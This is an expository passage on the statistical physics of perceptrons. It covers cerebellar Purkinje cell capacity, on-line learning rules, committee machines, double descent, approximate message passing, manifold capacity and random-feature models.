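| 50% | 66% | 69,000 |
| 70% | 89% | 47,000 |
| 80% | 97% | 39,000 |
| 90% | 99% | 36,000 |

The best estimate is about 40,000 associations per cell. The fit also suggested that the cell should fire for 37 per cent of the patterns, so each association carries nearly one bit. The total is about 5 kilobytes per cell, or 0.25 bits per synapse.

That figure is an upper limit because it assumes perfect recall. With a margin of 0.8 mV, reliable recall requires the noise in the cell to stay below about 0.4 mV, and Brunel and colleagues thought the real noise was probably larger. They concluded that Purkinje cells store associations with some errors, which the next stage of the brain could reduce by averaging over several cells. If the cell got 10 per cent of each kind of label wrong at the same load, the channel formula would give only 0.13 bits per synapse.

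### Objections and later models

The model treats all associations as independent, which Brunel and colleagues call "unrealistic" in their 2025 review because successive moments of a movement resemble each other. Clopath, Nadal and Brunel (2012), in *Storage of Correlated Patterns in Standard and Bistable Purkinje Cell Models*, calculated the effect of correlated inputs and outputs. The number of associations the cell can store increases with both correlations, but the distribution of weights at capacity stays the same. It also stays the same if the cell is bistable, meaning that over a range of inputs it can remain either active or inactive, depending on its past. The fit therefore does not depend on the assumption of independence, although the figure of 40,000 might. One also cannot infer from the weights how correlated the learned patterns were.

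Binary outputs are another simplification, because the firing rate of a Purkinje cell varies continuously during a movement. Claudia Clopath and Nicolas Brunel later studied a perceptron with continuous inputs and outputs. Its weights had a similar distribution at capacity, and it stored the most when its inputs were sparse.

Other causes of silent synapses are harder to rule out. In 2004 most neuroscientists regarded them as a stage in the development of new synapses. Brunel and colleagues replied that this does not explain why so many persist in adults. In their theory, silent synapses are a reserve that the cell needs to learn new associations, and removing them would cut its capacity to do so to about a fifth. They also noted that other models, mostly based on rules that depend on the timing of impulses, had produced different distributions, with weights clustered at both limits or a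 peak at a positive value. That is evidence against those rules. But any process that keeps pushing weights down against a barrier at zero will leave many there, so a good fit does not prove that the cell stores as much as it can.

Brunel and colleagues proposed a more direct test. If experimenters blocked a Purkinje cell's impulses during a learned movement, its voltage peaks should form two groups, one above the threshold and one below, unless noise blurs them together. Comparing young and adult animals would be less conclusive, because a young animal that has learned little should have fewer silent synapses than an adult, but more if it has learned its few associations very reliably.

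Experiments have given mixed support to the prediction that granule-cell activity is sparse. Several groups that imaged granule cells in mice and zebrafish larvae found dense activity, while two more recent studies found sparse activity. One of the later groups attributed the difference to the simple tasks in the earlier experiments.

The 2025 review treats the perceptron as a starting point for a theory of the cerebellum. A perceptron responds only to its present inputs, but an animal that blinks before a puff of air must time the blink from a signal that may already have ended. Later theories therefore add cells that respond with a range of delays. Climbing fibres sometimes carry signals about reward as well as errors, and it is unclear how each Purkinje cell could receive its own error signal in a complex movement. Volker Steuber and colleagues trained a much more detailed model of the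 cell, which distinguished learned patterns by the length of a pause in its firing rather than by whether it fired. Brunel and colleagues consider it a central challenge to bridge the large gap between such detailed models and the simple ones that theorists can solve.

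## Learning one example at a time, and networks of several perceptrons

Gardner's method describes the weights a perceptron can have after training, but not how its error falls during training. In the 1990s physicists calculated how the error falls, and they also extended the theory to small networks of perceptrons. Training was easier to analyse than Gardner's volume if each example was used only once. The networks were harder to analyse than a single perceptron, because replica symmetry failed even for continuous weights that made no errors.

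### A new example at every step

In on-line learning, the student updates its weights on one example at a time and uses each example only once, so the load $\alpha$ measures time as well as data. Each new input is independent of the student's current weights, so the calculation needs no replicas.

Let the teacher's weights $w^T$ have squared length $N$, and let the student's weights $w$ have length $\ell\sqrt N$ and make an angle with cosine $R$ to the teacher. For a new input $\xi$, the student's weighted sum is $\ell u$ and the teacher's is $v$. Both $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian with variance 1, and their correlation is $R$. Most simple learning rules add a multiple of the input, multiplied by its label $y$:

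$$w\;\rightarrow\;w+\frac{F}{\sqrt N}\,y\,\xi.$$

The Hebb rule has $F=1$ for every example. Rosenblatt's rule has $F=1$ after a mistake and $F=0$ otherwise.

One example changes the scalar product of student and teacher by $F|v|$, and the student's squared length by $2\ell F\,yu+F^2$. These changes are random, but over many examples they add up to their averages. For large $N$ this gives two differential equations:

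$$\frac{d(\ell R)}{d\alpha}=\langle F|v|\rangle,\qquad \frac{d(\ell^2)}{d\alpha}=2\ell\,\langle F\,yu\rangle+\langle F^2\rangle.$$

Combining them gives the change in the overlap:

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha}=\frac1\ell\big\langle F\,(|v|-R\,yu)\big\rangle-\frac{R}{2\ell^2}\langle F^2\rangle.$$

The first term turns the student towards the teacher. The second reduces their alignment, because every correction also adds a random part at right angles to both vectors. The averages depend only on $\ell$ and $R$, so these two numbers are enough to track a student with a million weights.

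Mace and Coolen, in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of the Dynamics of Learning in Perceptrons*, compared such equations with simulations of 1,000 weights and found almost perfect agreement. They also point out that the equations do not apply if a few weights dominate the student or the teacher, because the weighted sums are then not Gaussian.

### How fast the error falls

For the Hebb rule, the equations reproduce the earlier learning curve, with an error of about $0.40/\sqrt\alpha$, because the rule adds each example once anyway. The error of Rosenblatt's rule falls more slowly, as $0.28/\alpha^{1/3}$, which is surprising because this rule corrects mistakes and the Hebb rule does not.

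This happens because a correction of fixed size turns a long weight vector less than a short one, so the error can become small only if the vector grows. Under the Hebb rule, the vector's length $\ell$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Under Rosenblatt's rule, $\ell$ grows only when the student makes a mistake, which becomes rare, and it settles near $0.13/\varepsilon$. For the same reason, a student that starts with a short vector and an error of only 2.5 per cent gets worse at first under either rule.

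The remedy is to make the corrections smaller as training proceeds. If their size relative to $\ell$ falls as $5.0/\alpha$, the error under Rosenblatt's rule falls as $1.27/\alpha$. The theory gives this schedule in advance, so using it does not require measuring the student's error. The same tuning does not improve the Hebb rule at large loads.

An on-line version of the AdaTron instead makes each correction proportional to the size of the wrong sum, with $F=\gamma\ell|u|$ after a mistake. With $\gamma=1$ the correction brings the sum to zero, and with $\gamma=2$ it reverses its sign. The best constant $\gamma$ is 1.5, which gives an error of $1.33/\alpha$. If $\gamma$ is 3 or above, the student cannot converge to the teacher's weights.

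In 1992 Osame Kinouchi and Nestor Caticha looked for the best possible $F$. It may depend on the student's sum and the label, but not on the size of the teacher's sum, which the student never sees. Let $m(u,y)$ be the average of $|v|$ over all inputs with the same $u$ and $y$. The overlap then rises fastest if

$$F=\frac{\ell}{R}\,\big[m(u,y)-R\,yu\big].$$

The student thus estimates the teacher's sum from the label and corrects its weights by the difference between this estimate and what it expected. At the start of training, $u$ gives almost no information about $v$, so $F$ is the same for every example, as in the Hebb rule. Towards the end, the rule corrects clear mistakes as the AdaTron does with $\gamma=1$. But it also changes the weights when the student answered correctly with its own sum close to zero, which lowers the error from $1.5/\alpha$ to $0.88/\alpha$.

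| Rule | Error at large $\alpha$ | Examples per weight for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt, fixed corrections | $0.28/\alpha^{1/3}$ | 21,500 |
| Hebb | $0.40/\sqrt\alpha$ | 1,600 |
| AdaTron, $\gamma=1.5$ | $1.33/\alpha$ | 133 |
| Rosenblatt, shrinking corrections | $1.27/\alpha$ | 127 |
| Best on-line rule | $0.88/\alpha$ | 88 |
| Vote of all consistent students | $0.44/\alpha$ | 44 |

The best on-line rule therefore needs only twice as many examples as the Bayes-optimal vote, even though it stores nothing but its current weights while the vote keeps every example.

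Physicists themselves saw that the main weakness of this theory was its assumption that the same example never appears twice. For this reason, *Supervised learning with restricted training sets* describes the early studies as far removed from real-world training. When a program goes through a fixed set many times, its weights depend on the examples it is about to see again, so two numbers are no longer enough. Gabrié and colleagues report that physicists now have equations for this case, at least for the perceptron, but the equations link the state of the weights at every pair of times and are hard to solve. The choice of teacher also matters, because Rosenblatt's rule generally does not converge to the student with the lowest error if no perceptron can reproduce the teacher's labels.

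### Committees and parity machines

The simplest networks with a hidden layer combine the outputs of $K$ perceptrons by a fixed rule, so only the perceptrons learn. Each output is +1 or −1. A committee machine takes the majority of the outputs, with $K$ odd, and a parity machine takes their product. A parity machine with two units can compute XOR if one unit copies the first input and the other reverses the second. In a tree machine, each hidden unit has its own $N/K$ inputs, while in a fully connected machine, every hidden unit receives all $N$ inputs.

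Graeme Mitchison and Richard Durbin used Cover's count in 1989 to limit what such machines can store. In a tree machine, each hidden unit can label $P$ patterns in at most $C(P,N/K)$ ways, so the whole hidden layer can produce at most $C(P,N/K)^K$ tables of outputs. Each table determines one labelling by the machine. To store random labels, the machine must be able to produce a good share of all $2^P$ labellings, and for large $N$ this requires

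$$K\,h\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha K}\right)\ge1,$$

where $h$ is again the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no choice and $\alpha$ is the number of patterns per weight. For large $K$ the limit grows roughly as $\log_2K$. It also holds for fully connected machines.

Replica symmetry predicts capacities above this limit. For the parity machine, the prediction follows from the cavity condition that the squared adjustments for all the patterns add up to $N$ at capacity. Half of the patterns need an adjustment, and flipping the hidden unit whose weighted sum is closest to zero is enough to correct each one. With two units, the smaller of the two squared sums averages $1-2/\pi$, or about 0.36, so the predicted capacity is $2/(1-2/\pi)$, or about 5.50, compared with the counting limit of 4.54.

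| Hidden units in a tree machine | Counting limit | Replica symmetry, parity | Replica symmetry, committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.54 | 5.50 | no majority |
| 3 | 5.42 | 10.4 | 4.02 |
| Many | about $\log_2K$ | $2K^2/\pi$ | $4.8\sqrt K$ |

The prediction fails because a machine can store one pattern in several ways. In a parity machine with two units, the hidden outputs (+,+) and (−,−) both give the label +1. Two solutions that use different hidden outputs for many patterns can have very different weights, and the weights halfway between them are usually not a solution. The region of solutions is therefore not convex, and a single overlap cannot describe it.

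E. Barkai, David Hansel and Sompolinsky studied the capacity of the committee machine in 1992, as did a group around Andreas Engel, working independently. Barkai and colleagues found that replica symmetry becomes unstable well below capacity, where the solutions break up into many separate regions, and their simulations with three hidden units supported this. Including one step of replica symmetry breaking lowers the calculated capacity for three units from 4.02 to about 3.0.

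### Counting internal representations

Rémi Monasson and Riccardo Zecchina found a more transparent calculation in 1995. An internal representation is the list of hidden outputs for a pattern. Once these lists are fixed for all patterns, every hidden unit has its own labels to reproduce, as in Gardner's problem, and its solutions form a single convex region. The total volume of solutions is then a sum over tables of hidden outputs,

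$$V=\sum_{T}V_T,$$

and the complications lie only in the number of tables and their different volumes. Monasson and Zecchina averaged the logarithm of $\sum_TV_T^{\,r}$. With $r=1$, this sum is the volume itself. As $r$ goes to zero, it counts every table that the hidden units can produce, however small its volume.

The network reaches its capacity when the tables that supply most of the volume are no longer exponentially many. The binary perceptron reaches its capacity in much the same way, but its weights are discrete, whereas here only the tables are.

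The calculation also explains the limit of Mitchison and Durbin. There are $2^{(K-1)P}$ tables that give the right labels, and the hidden units can produce each one with probability $\big(C(P,N/K)/2^P\big)^K$. The expected number of tables they can produce is therefore $C(P,N/K)^K/2^P$, which falls below one exactly at the counting limit. The limit thus comes from an annealed average, and the true capacity cannot be higher. For parity machines with many units, the limit and the true capacity agree to leading order, at $\log_2K$. For large committees, Monasson and Zecchina found in 1996 that the capacity grows only as $\frac{16}{\pi}\sqrt{\ln K}$.

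These are still replica calculations, but in 2023 Mihailo Stojnic proved that the replica-symmetric capacity of a tree committee is an upper bound on its true capacity for any odd number of units. For three and five units, this bound is tighter than Mitchison and Durbin's, which had stood for more than thirty years.

The single perceptron is a fairly good guide to how much networks of several perceptrons can store. It holds two patterns per weight, and a hidden layer raises this number only logarithmically with the layer's size. It is a poor guide to the geometry of their solutions, which do not form one connected region as the single perceptron's do.

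### A student that learns the average first

On-line learning made it possible to follow the training of a network with hidden units. Biehl and Schwarze introduced a convenient version of the committee machine, the soft committee machine, which adds up the smooth outputs of its hidden units instead of taking a majority vote. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla solved its learning dynamics for any number of student hidden units $K$ and teacher hidden units $M$.

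If $u_i$ and $v_n$ are the weighted sums of the student's and the teacher's hidden units, the two outputs are $\sum_i g(u_i)$ and $\sum_n g(v_n)$, with $g(u)=\mathrm{erf}(u/\sqrt2)$. The error is half the average squared difference between them. After each example, gradient descent changes the weights of unit $i$ in proportion to

$$\delta_i=g'(u_i)\Big[\sum_n g(v_n)-\sum_j g(u_j)\Big].$$

The scalar products $R_{in}$ between student and teacher units, and $Q_{ik}$ between student units, then follow equations of the same form as those for one perceptron:

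$$\frac{dR_{in}}{d\alpha}=\eta\,\langle\delta_i v_n\rangle,\qquad \frac{dQ_{ik}}{d\alpha}=\eta\,\langle\delta_iu_k+\delta_ku_i\rangle+\eta^2\langle\delta_i\delta_k\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\alpha$ is the number of examples per input, not per weight. In a shorter paper, *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla worked out all the averages explicitly. With three units in each network, 15 equations describe the whole course of training.

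Their main example has three student units and a teacher whose three weight vectors are perpendicular and have unit length. The error quickly drops from about 0.5, the value for a student that always outputs zero, to about 0.02, and stays there for a long time before falling again. On this plateau, all three student units point in nearly the same direction, that of the average of the teacher's three vectors, which is 55 degrees from each teacher vector.

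The plateau arises because $g$ is nearly linear for small sums, and a sum of linear units depends only on the sum of their weight vectors. The student first learns this linear part, which a single unit could also learn. The best purely linear student would have an error of 0.0225, and the theory for small learning rates gives 0.0203 on the plateau. The error has therefore fallen by 96 per cent from its initial value before any student unit has aligned with a particular teacher unit.

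To reduce the error further, each student unit must specialise on a different teacher unit. The symmetric state is unstable, so tiny differences between the units grow exponentially. At first these differences do not affect the error, so the curve looks flat even though the student is already changing. With three units and $\eta=0.1$, the differences grow by a factor of $e$ about every 220 examples per input. Once the units have specialised, the error falls exponentially to zero if the learning rate is below about $5.4/K$. The error of a single perceptron with threshold output falls only as $1/\alpha$, because its output jumps at the boundary.

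The plateau in this example is somewhat artificially long. Saad and Solla started the overlaps below $10^{-12}$, so the differences take more than 5,000 examples per input to become noticeable. Random weights with a million inputs would overlap by about 0.001, which would shorten the plateau to roughly 1,000 examples per input. Its length grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so the plateau does not disappear in large networks.

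A higher learning rate shortens the plateau but raises the error on it, because it leaves random components in the weights. A better learning rule can also shorten the plateau. In *Functional optimization of online algorithms in multilayer neural networks*, Vicente and Caticha applied the idea of the optimal perceptron rule to soft committees and found much shorter plateaus than with back-propagation.

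If the student has fewer units than the teacher, it goes through similar stages but cannot reach zero error. For large $K$ and a learning rate that slowly falls to zero, each teacher unit without a matching student unit adds about 0.0075 to the final error, less than 5 per cent of what it would add if no student unit aligned with it. The student units all align slightly with the unmatched teacher unit and reproduce the linear part of its output.

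### Specialisation with a fixed training set

Committee machines that learn from a fixed training set also specialise, as Gabrié and colleagues describe. Even the Bayes-optimal student does so only above a critical number of examples, and below that number a committee does no better than a linear model. Benjamin Aubin and colleagues derived this transition rigorously in 2018, and Sebastian Goldt and colleagues rigorously derived the on-line equations in 2019.

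Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, found that the kind of transition to specialisation depends on the number of hidden units. Their results are exact for training at high temperature. With two hidden units, specialisation sets in gradually at the critical size of the training set. With three or more, it appears abruptly, and the unspecialised state remains metastable beyond that point. The difference comes from symmetry, because swapping the units in a network of two turns any small deviation from the symmetric state into its opposite, which makes the two directions equivalent. No swap does this with three or more units. Magnets with three equivalent states change abruptly for the same reason.

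A single perceptron learns a matching teacher in a jump only if its weights are binary. A committee of perceptrons can do so even with continuous weights, because its units are interchangeable and the student has to break that symmetry. Biehl (2021) notes in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited* that physicists have often found such transitions in student-teacher models, and that deep learning has revived interest in them.

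Goldt and colleagues also studied students with more hidden units than their teacher. If each hidden unit's contribution to the output is fixed, the extra units only add noise and the error rises. If the student can also learn these contributions, several of its units specialise on the same teacher unit. The student then averages over them, which reduces the error, as averaging does when many perceptrons vote.

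In 2025 Yunwei Ren and colleagues extended the on-line analysis to teachers with many hidden units of unequal strength. They proved that the student learns each teacher unit abruptly, at a time that depends on its strength. If the strengths follow a power law, the many sudden steps in a large network add up to a smooth power-law decline of the total error.

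## What passed into present learning theory

Physicists studying the perceptron were the first to derive several results of present learning theory. Some reached the current literature through people who worked in both fields, but researchers unaware of the older work also rediscovered some. The best-known example is double descent, in which a model's error on new inputs falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as the model grows.

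### An error peak at one example per weight

The peak already occurs in the pseudo-inverse rule, which makes every example's weighted sum equal its target where possible. With fewer examples than weights, many weight vectors do this, and the rule picks the shortest. With more examples, usually no weight vector fits them all exactly, and the rule minimises the sum of squared deviations.

The problem appears even in a linear unit with two weights. The teacher's weights are (1, 0), so the correct targets for the three inputs below are 1, 1 and 0, but the first two training targets contain small errors.

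| Examples | Input just added | Target | Student's weights | Squared distance from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.1) | 1.1 | (1.09, 0.11) | 0.02 |
| 2 | (1, −0.1) | 0.9 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0.02) | 0.0004 |

The first two inputs are nearly parallel, so the student has to raise its second weight to 1 to produce a difference of 0.2 between their outputs. With only one example, it could keep that weight small, and the third example shows directly that the weight should be near zero. The errors do the most harm when there are just enough examples to determine the weights.

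Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, worked out the mechanism for large $N$ using the matrix of correlations between the inputs, $A_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_\mu\xi_i^\mu\xi_j^\mu$. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of this matrix measures how firmly the examples fix the weights along one direction, and errors of variance $\sigma^2$ in the targets add $\sigma^2/\lambda$ to the student's squared error along that direction. At load $\alpha$, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is $(\sqrt\alpha-1)^2$, which is 0.17 at a load of 2, 0.0024 at 1.1, and zero at 1.

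Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2022), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the resulting error for a much wider class of inputs. For independent inputs and a teacher of squared length $N$, it is

$$1-\alpha+\sigma^2\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\quad(\alpha<1),\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha-1}\quad(\alpha>1).$$

This is the average squared difference between the student's output and the noise-free teacher's, and a student with zero weights has an error of 1. The term $1-\alpha$ is the part of the teacher that lies outside the space spanned by the inputs, about which the examples contain no information. Krogh and Hertz had found this term for noise-free targets, where the error falls to zero above a load of 1. The other terms are the amplified noise.

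A remedy was known almost as early. Krogh and Hertz (1992), in *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise*, showed that weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, suppresses the overfitting if its strength equals the variance of the noise. For $\sigma^2=0.25$ the errors are:

| Load | Pseudo-inverse rule | With the best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
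| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.39 |
| 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.058 |

Early stopping also hides the peak, because gradient descent learns the weakly constrained directions last. The time needed to learn them grows as $1/(\sqrt\alpha-1)^2$, which is about 6 units at a load of $\alpha=2$ and 420 at $\alpha=1.1$.

If the targets are the labels of a teacher perceptron, the peak appears even when every label is correct. A linear unit cannot reproduce the sign of the teacher's sum $t$. Its best approximation is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,t$, and the remainder, with a variance of $1-2/\pi$ or about 0.36, acts as noise. The overlap between student and teacher then follows from the same formulas:

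$$R^2=\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\pi-2\alpha}\quad(\alpha<1),\qquad R^2=\frac{2(\alpha-1)}{2\alpha+\pi-4}\quad(\alpha>1).$$

Adding examples raises the student's error on new inputs from 33 per cent at a load of 0.6 to 50 per cent at a load of 1, which is no better than guessing. Adding more lowers the error to 21 per cent at a load of 2.

### Found twice

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak to simulations that Vallet and two colleagues published in 1989. Opper, Kinzel and two co-authors calculated it for infinite $N$ in 1990. Their theory also showed that the perceptron of maximum stability has no peak and improves steadily. It only needs each product of label and weighted sum to be at least 1, so it never has to enlarge its weights to reduce a product that is already large enough. In 2000 the pattern-recognition researcher Robert Duin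 found the same steady improvement for linear support vector machines on real data. Later calculations, however, showed a peak for maximum-margin classifiers that receive only some of the inputs the teacher uses.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues introduced the name "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (2019). They kept the number of examples fixed and increased the number of parameters. With 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a linear classifier on random nonlinear features, the error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With many more features, it did better than the best small model. For a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images in ten classes, the error peaked near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. Beyond the peak, many parameter settings fit the data,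 and Belkin and colleagues attributed the second descent to a preference for small weights. Larger models contain solutions with smaller weights, and these tend to be smoother.

Belkin and colleagues called the pattern "previously unknown". They suggested that others might have missed it because classical statistics mostly worked with a small, fixed set of features, and because regularisation (such as weight decay) and early stopping both flatten the peak. They did cite a 1997 paper by the physicists Siegfried Bös and Opper among earlier observations of the transition in neural networks. Loog and colleagues objected in a letter to the journal, and the published answer was *Reply to Loog et al: Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon* (2020).

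The peak is the one the physicists had found, since it depends on the ratio of examples to weights and it matters little which of the two is varied. But the older formulas do not imply that the largest models are the best. In the simple case above, Hastie and colleagues show that the lowest error always occurs with fewer weights than examples. As the number of weights goes to infinity, the error approaches that of a student with zero weights. Very large models have the lowest error only under further conditions, for example if every added feature is a new noisy measurement of a few hidden variables that determine the target. Duin's curves on real data came closer to the modern finding than the physicists' curves did, and Belkin and colleagues extended it to two-layer networks and random forests.

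Machine learning researchers seem to have discovered double descent largely independently and to have cited the earlier work only later. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* (2024), for instance, attributes the first observations to Opper and colleagues and to the 1993 review by Watkin, Rau and Biehl, though Loog and colleagues attribute them to Vallet's simulations.

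### Mézard's equations as an algorithm

Approximate message passing has a much better documented ancestry. Mézard's cavity calculation of 1989 included equations for the average weights in a single sample, and one can try to solve them by repeated substitution. In the form that Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal errors and phase transitions in high-dimensional generalized linear models*, describe, the algorithm keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for every weight and repeats four steps:

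1. For each example, compute the weighted sum from the current estimates, then subtract the part that is there only because the weights have already adapted to this example.
2. Compare the result with the label to find how far the sum should move.
3. Add up these corrections over all the examples, which gives a noisy measurement of each weight.
4. Combine each measurement with what is known in advance, for instance that the weight is ±1, to get a new estimate and uncertainty.

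The subtraction in the first step comes from the cavity argument, which works out the effect of a pattern on weights trained without it. If the subtraction were left out, each example's own influence would be counted as new evidence.

Opper and Ole Winther tried an algorithm of the approximate message passing kind on small perceptrons in the 1990s. David Donoho, Arian Maleki and Andrea Montanari introduced the name in 2009 for a method of recovering sparse signals. According to Gabrié and colleagues, that work built on Erwin Bolthausen's rigorous analysis of the corresponding equations for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass. Sundeep Rangan extended the method to nonlinear outputs such as the sign function in 2011.

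For random inputs, one number, the overlap $R$, is enough to track the algorithm's progress. If the teacher's weights are Gaussian, each step puts the current value of $R$ into the right-hand side of the equation for the random consistent student and solves the left-hand side for the next value. Starting from $R=0$, the first step reproduces the Hebb rule. At a load of 2, the estimate's error is 23 per cent after one step, 19 after two and 18 after three, and it settles at 17 per cent, the error of the Bayes-optimal vote. A fast algorithm can therefore reach this optimum at any load when the weights are continuous.

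Barbier and colleagues also proved that the replica formulas give the true optimum, for the sign function and for a wide range of other outputs. The quantity they calculated is the logarithm, per weight, of the probability that a randomly chosen student assigns to all the observed labels. They showed that it converges to

$$\sup_q\,\inf_r\left[\psi(r)+\alpha\Psi(q)-\frac{rq}{2}\right].$$

Here $\psi(r)$ comes from the problem of guessing one weight from a noisy measurement of strength $r$, and $\Psi(q)$ from the problem of guessing one label when a share $q$ of the variance of the teacher's sum is known. The proof gradually transforms the original problem into these simple ones by making the labels depend less on the shared weights while separate noisy measurements give more information about each weight. At the end the weights are independent of one another, so the logarithms add up.

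To track the change along the way, the proof needs the overlap to stay close to its average. Showing this requires identities that follow from the Nishimori condition, so the theorem covers only students that use the correct model of how the teacher's weights and the labels were generated. It does not cover a student that minimises its training error. For convex penalties on errors, there are other proofs, some of which use approximate message passing.

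### What the data allow and what fast algorithms achieve

When the weights are binary, there is a range of loads in which the examples determine the teacher but message passing still stops at a poor solution. Barbier and colleagues call this range the hard phase and put it between 1.249 and 1.493, close to the older figures. Other teachers have one too:

| Teacher's weights | Output | Load that determines the teacher | Load that message passing needs |
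|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | Sign of the sum | 1.249 | 1.493 |
| ±1 | +1 if the sum's magnitude exceeds 0.67, otherwise −1 | 1 | 1.566 |
| Gaussian | Magnitude of the sum | 1 | 1.128 |

In the second case each label provides a full bit of information, so the rule can in principle be learned at a load of 1, the lowest possible for any rule with binary weights and labels. In practice the rule is very hard to learn. A standard network with two hidden layers learned it only approximately, even with considerably more examples than message passing needed.

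Losing the sign of the sum makes the teacher harder to learn by message passing when most of its weights are zero. If only a fraction $\rho$ of the weights are nonzero, slightly more than $\rho N$ magnitudes are enough to determine the teacher. Yet message passing does no better than chance with fewer than $N/2$ examples, however small $\rho$ is. When the outputs keep their signs, the number of examples message passing needs shrinks towards zero along with $\rho$.

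Györgyi found the value 1.493 in 1990 as the load at which the poor solution of the replica equations disappears, but he did not relate it to algorithms. Its interpretation as the limit of a particular fast algorithm is recent. Sompolinsky, Seung and Tishby expected random searches to stay trapped up to a higher load, about 1.63.

Barbier and colleagues conjectured that no efficient algorithm does better than message passing in the hard phase. In 2021 Min Jae Song, Ilias Zadik and Joan Bruna disproved this for the last row of the table by showing that lattice reduction, a method from number theory, recovers the teacher from $N+1$ magnitudes. The method relies on the many exact digits of each output and fails with any realistic noise. A one-bit label has no such digits, so the method does not close the gap for the binary perceptron.

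### The capacity of a perceptron for categories

In 2018 SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Sompolinsky extended Gardner's calculation to neuroscience. A brain has to give the same answer to many views of one object, so they replaced each pattern with an object manifold, the set of all activity patterns that an object evokes as its position, size or lighting changes. All the points of a manifold must get the same label. The capacity is the largest number of manifolds per weight for which a random labelling is typically separable.

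Suppose each manifold is a $D$-dimensional ball whose radius is $r$ times the distance of its centre from the origin. A typical weight vector has components along the ball's $D$ axes about as large as those in other directions, so in units of stability the ball extends about $r\sqrt D$ from its centre towards the hyperplane. The whole ball is on the correct side if its centre has at least this stability. For small $r$ and large $D$, the capacity is therefore approximately Gardner's $\alpha_c(\kappa)$ with $\kappa=r\sqrt D$. For $r=0.1$, this gives 0.96 objects per weight when $D=25$ and 0.52 when $D=100$.

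If the manifolds are very large, the hyperplane must run parallel to every axis of every manifold. This uses up $PD$ of the $N$ dimensions. Cover's count applies to the rest and gives $P=2(N-PD)$, or

$$\alpha_c=\frac{2}{1+2D}.$$

For irregular manifolds, the replica calculation gives an effective radius and an effective dimension, which depend mostly on the points closest to the hyperplane. These points act as support vectors.

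In 2020, Uri Cohen and colleagues measured manifold capacity in networks trained to recognise images. The capacity rose from early to late layers, mainly because the manifolds became smaller, they had fewer dimensions, and their centres became less correlated. Researchers have since applied the measure to recordings from animals' brains. In 2023, Thomas Yerxa and colleagues used it as an objective for training networks without labels, and in 2025, Chi-Ning Chou and colleagues used it to measure how much a network changes its features during training.

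The measure can be used to compare a brain area directly with a layer of a network. But it assumes that a single linear unit reads out all the neurons, and it averages over random groupings of the objects. An animal needs only a few particular groupings, and a population of neurons could separate those well even if its capacity is low.

Capacity can also serve as a test for chance results when a study picks the measurements that best separate its patients. Suppose it uses the best tenth of $N$ measurements. For a tenth chosen in advance, Cover's limit is $0.2N$ patients. With random labels and more patients than this, a typical selection fails, but Xu and colleagues explain that exponentially many unusual selections still succeed up to a larger number of patients. There are about $2^{0.47N}$ ways to choose a tenth of the measurements, and the expected number of successful choices falls below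 one at about $0.93N$ patients, so the true limit cannot be higher than that. Searching through the measurements may still make random labels look separable for several times as many patients as Cover's limit suggests.

### Random features

In an ordinary perceptron the number of weights equals the number of inputs, so one cannot enlarge the model without changing the task. The random-feature model, a two-layer network, avoids this restriction. Its $K$ hidden units keep their random initial weights, and training changes only the output weights. The model is in effect a perceptron that receives $K$ random nonlinear functions of the inputs.

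Physicists and mathematicians can solve it because of a property called Gaussian equivalence. When $N$, $K$ and the number of examples $P$ grow in proportion, each hidden unit acts like a linear unit with independent noise added. For hidden units that output a sign, the linear part accounts for 64 per cent of the variance and the noise for the rest, by the same calculation as for the labels above. Gabrié and colleagues report that mathematicians first proved such an equivalence for squared errors and then extended it to general convex penalties.

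These solutions reproduce the whole double-descent curve, with its peak where the model has just enough parameters to fit the data. Part of the peak comes from the random choice of features, so averaging the outputs of several networks with different features reduces it. *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression* describes a peak at the same threshold in a model whose features are not random. That peak is due entirely to noisy labels, so observing a peak in an experiment is not enough to identify its cause.

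The model also has a direct link to deep networks. If a very wide network starts at weights $\theta_0$ and training changes them only by a small amount $\beta$, its output is approximately

$$f(x;\theta_0+\beta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\beta.$$

This is linear in $\beta$, so the network behaves like a linear unit whose inputs are the fixed features $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$. Theorists call this lazy training and have proved that training stays in this regime under certain conditions on the network's scale and width. The mathematics of the perceptron then applies to networks of any depth, though the features are more complicated than those in the solved models.

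### Do fixed features miss the point?

Critics can use Gaussian equivalence to argue against the theory. If each hidden unit is only a linear unit with noise, a random-feature model trained on a number of examples proportional to $N$ can learn only the linear part of its target. Suppose the label is the sign of the product of two inputs, as in XOR. The linear part of this rule is zero, so the model does no better than chance. Gabrié and colleagues describe a related case in which random features could not separate some arrangements of input clusters, but a two-layer network that adapted its hidden weights could. Hastie and colleagues also acknowledge that learning the features could significantly change a network's behaviour.

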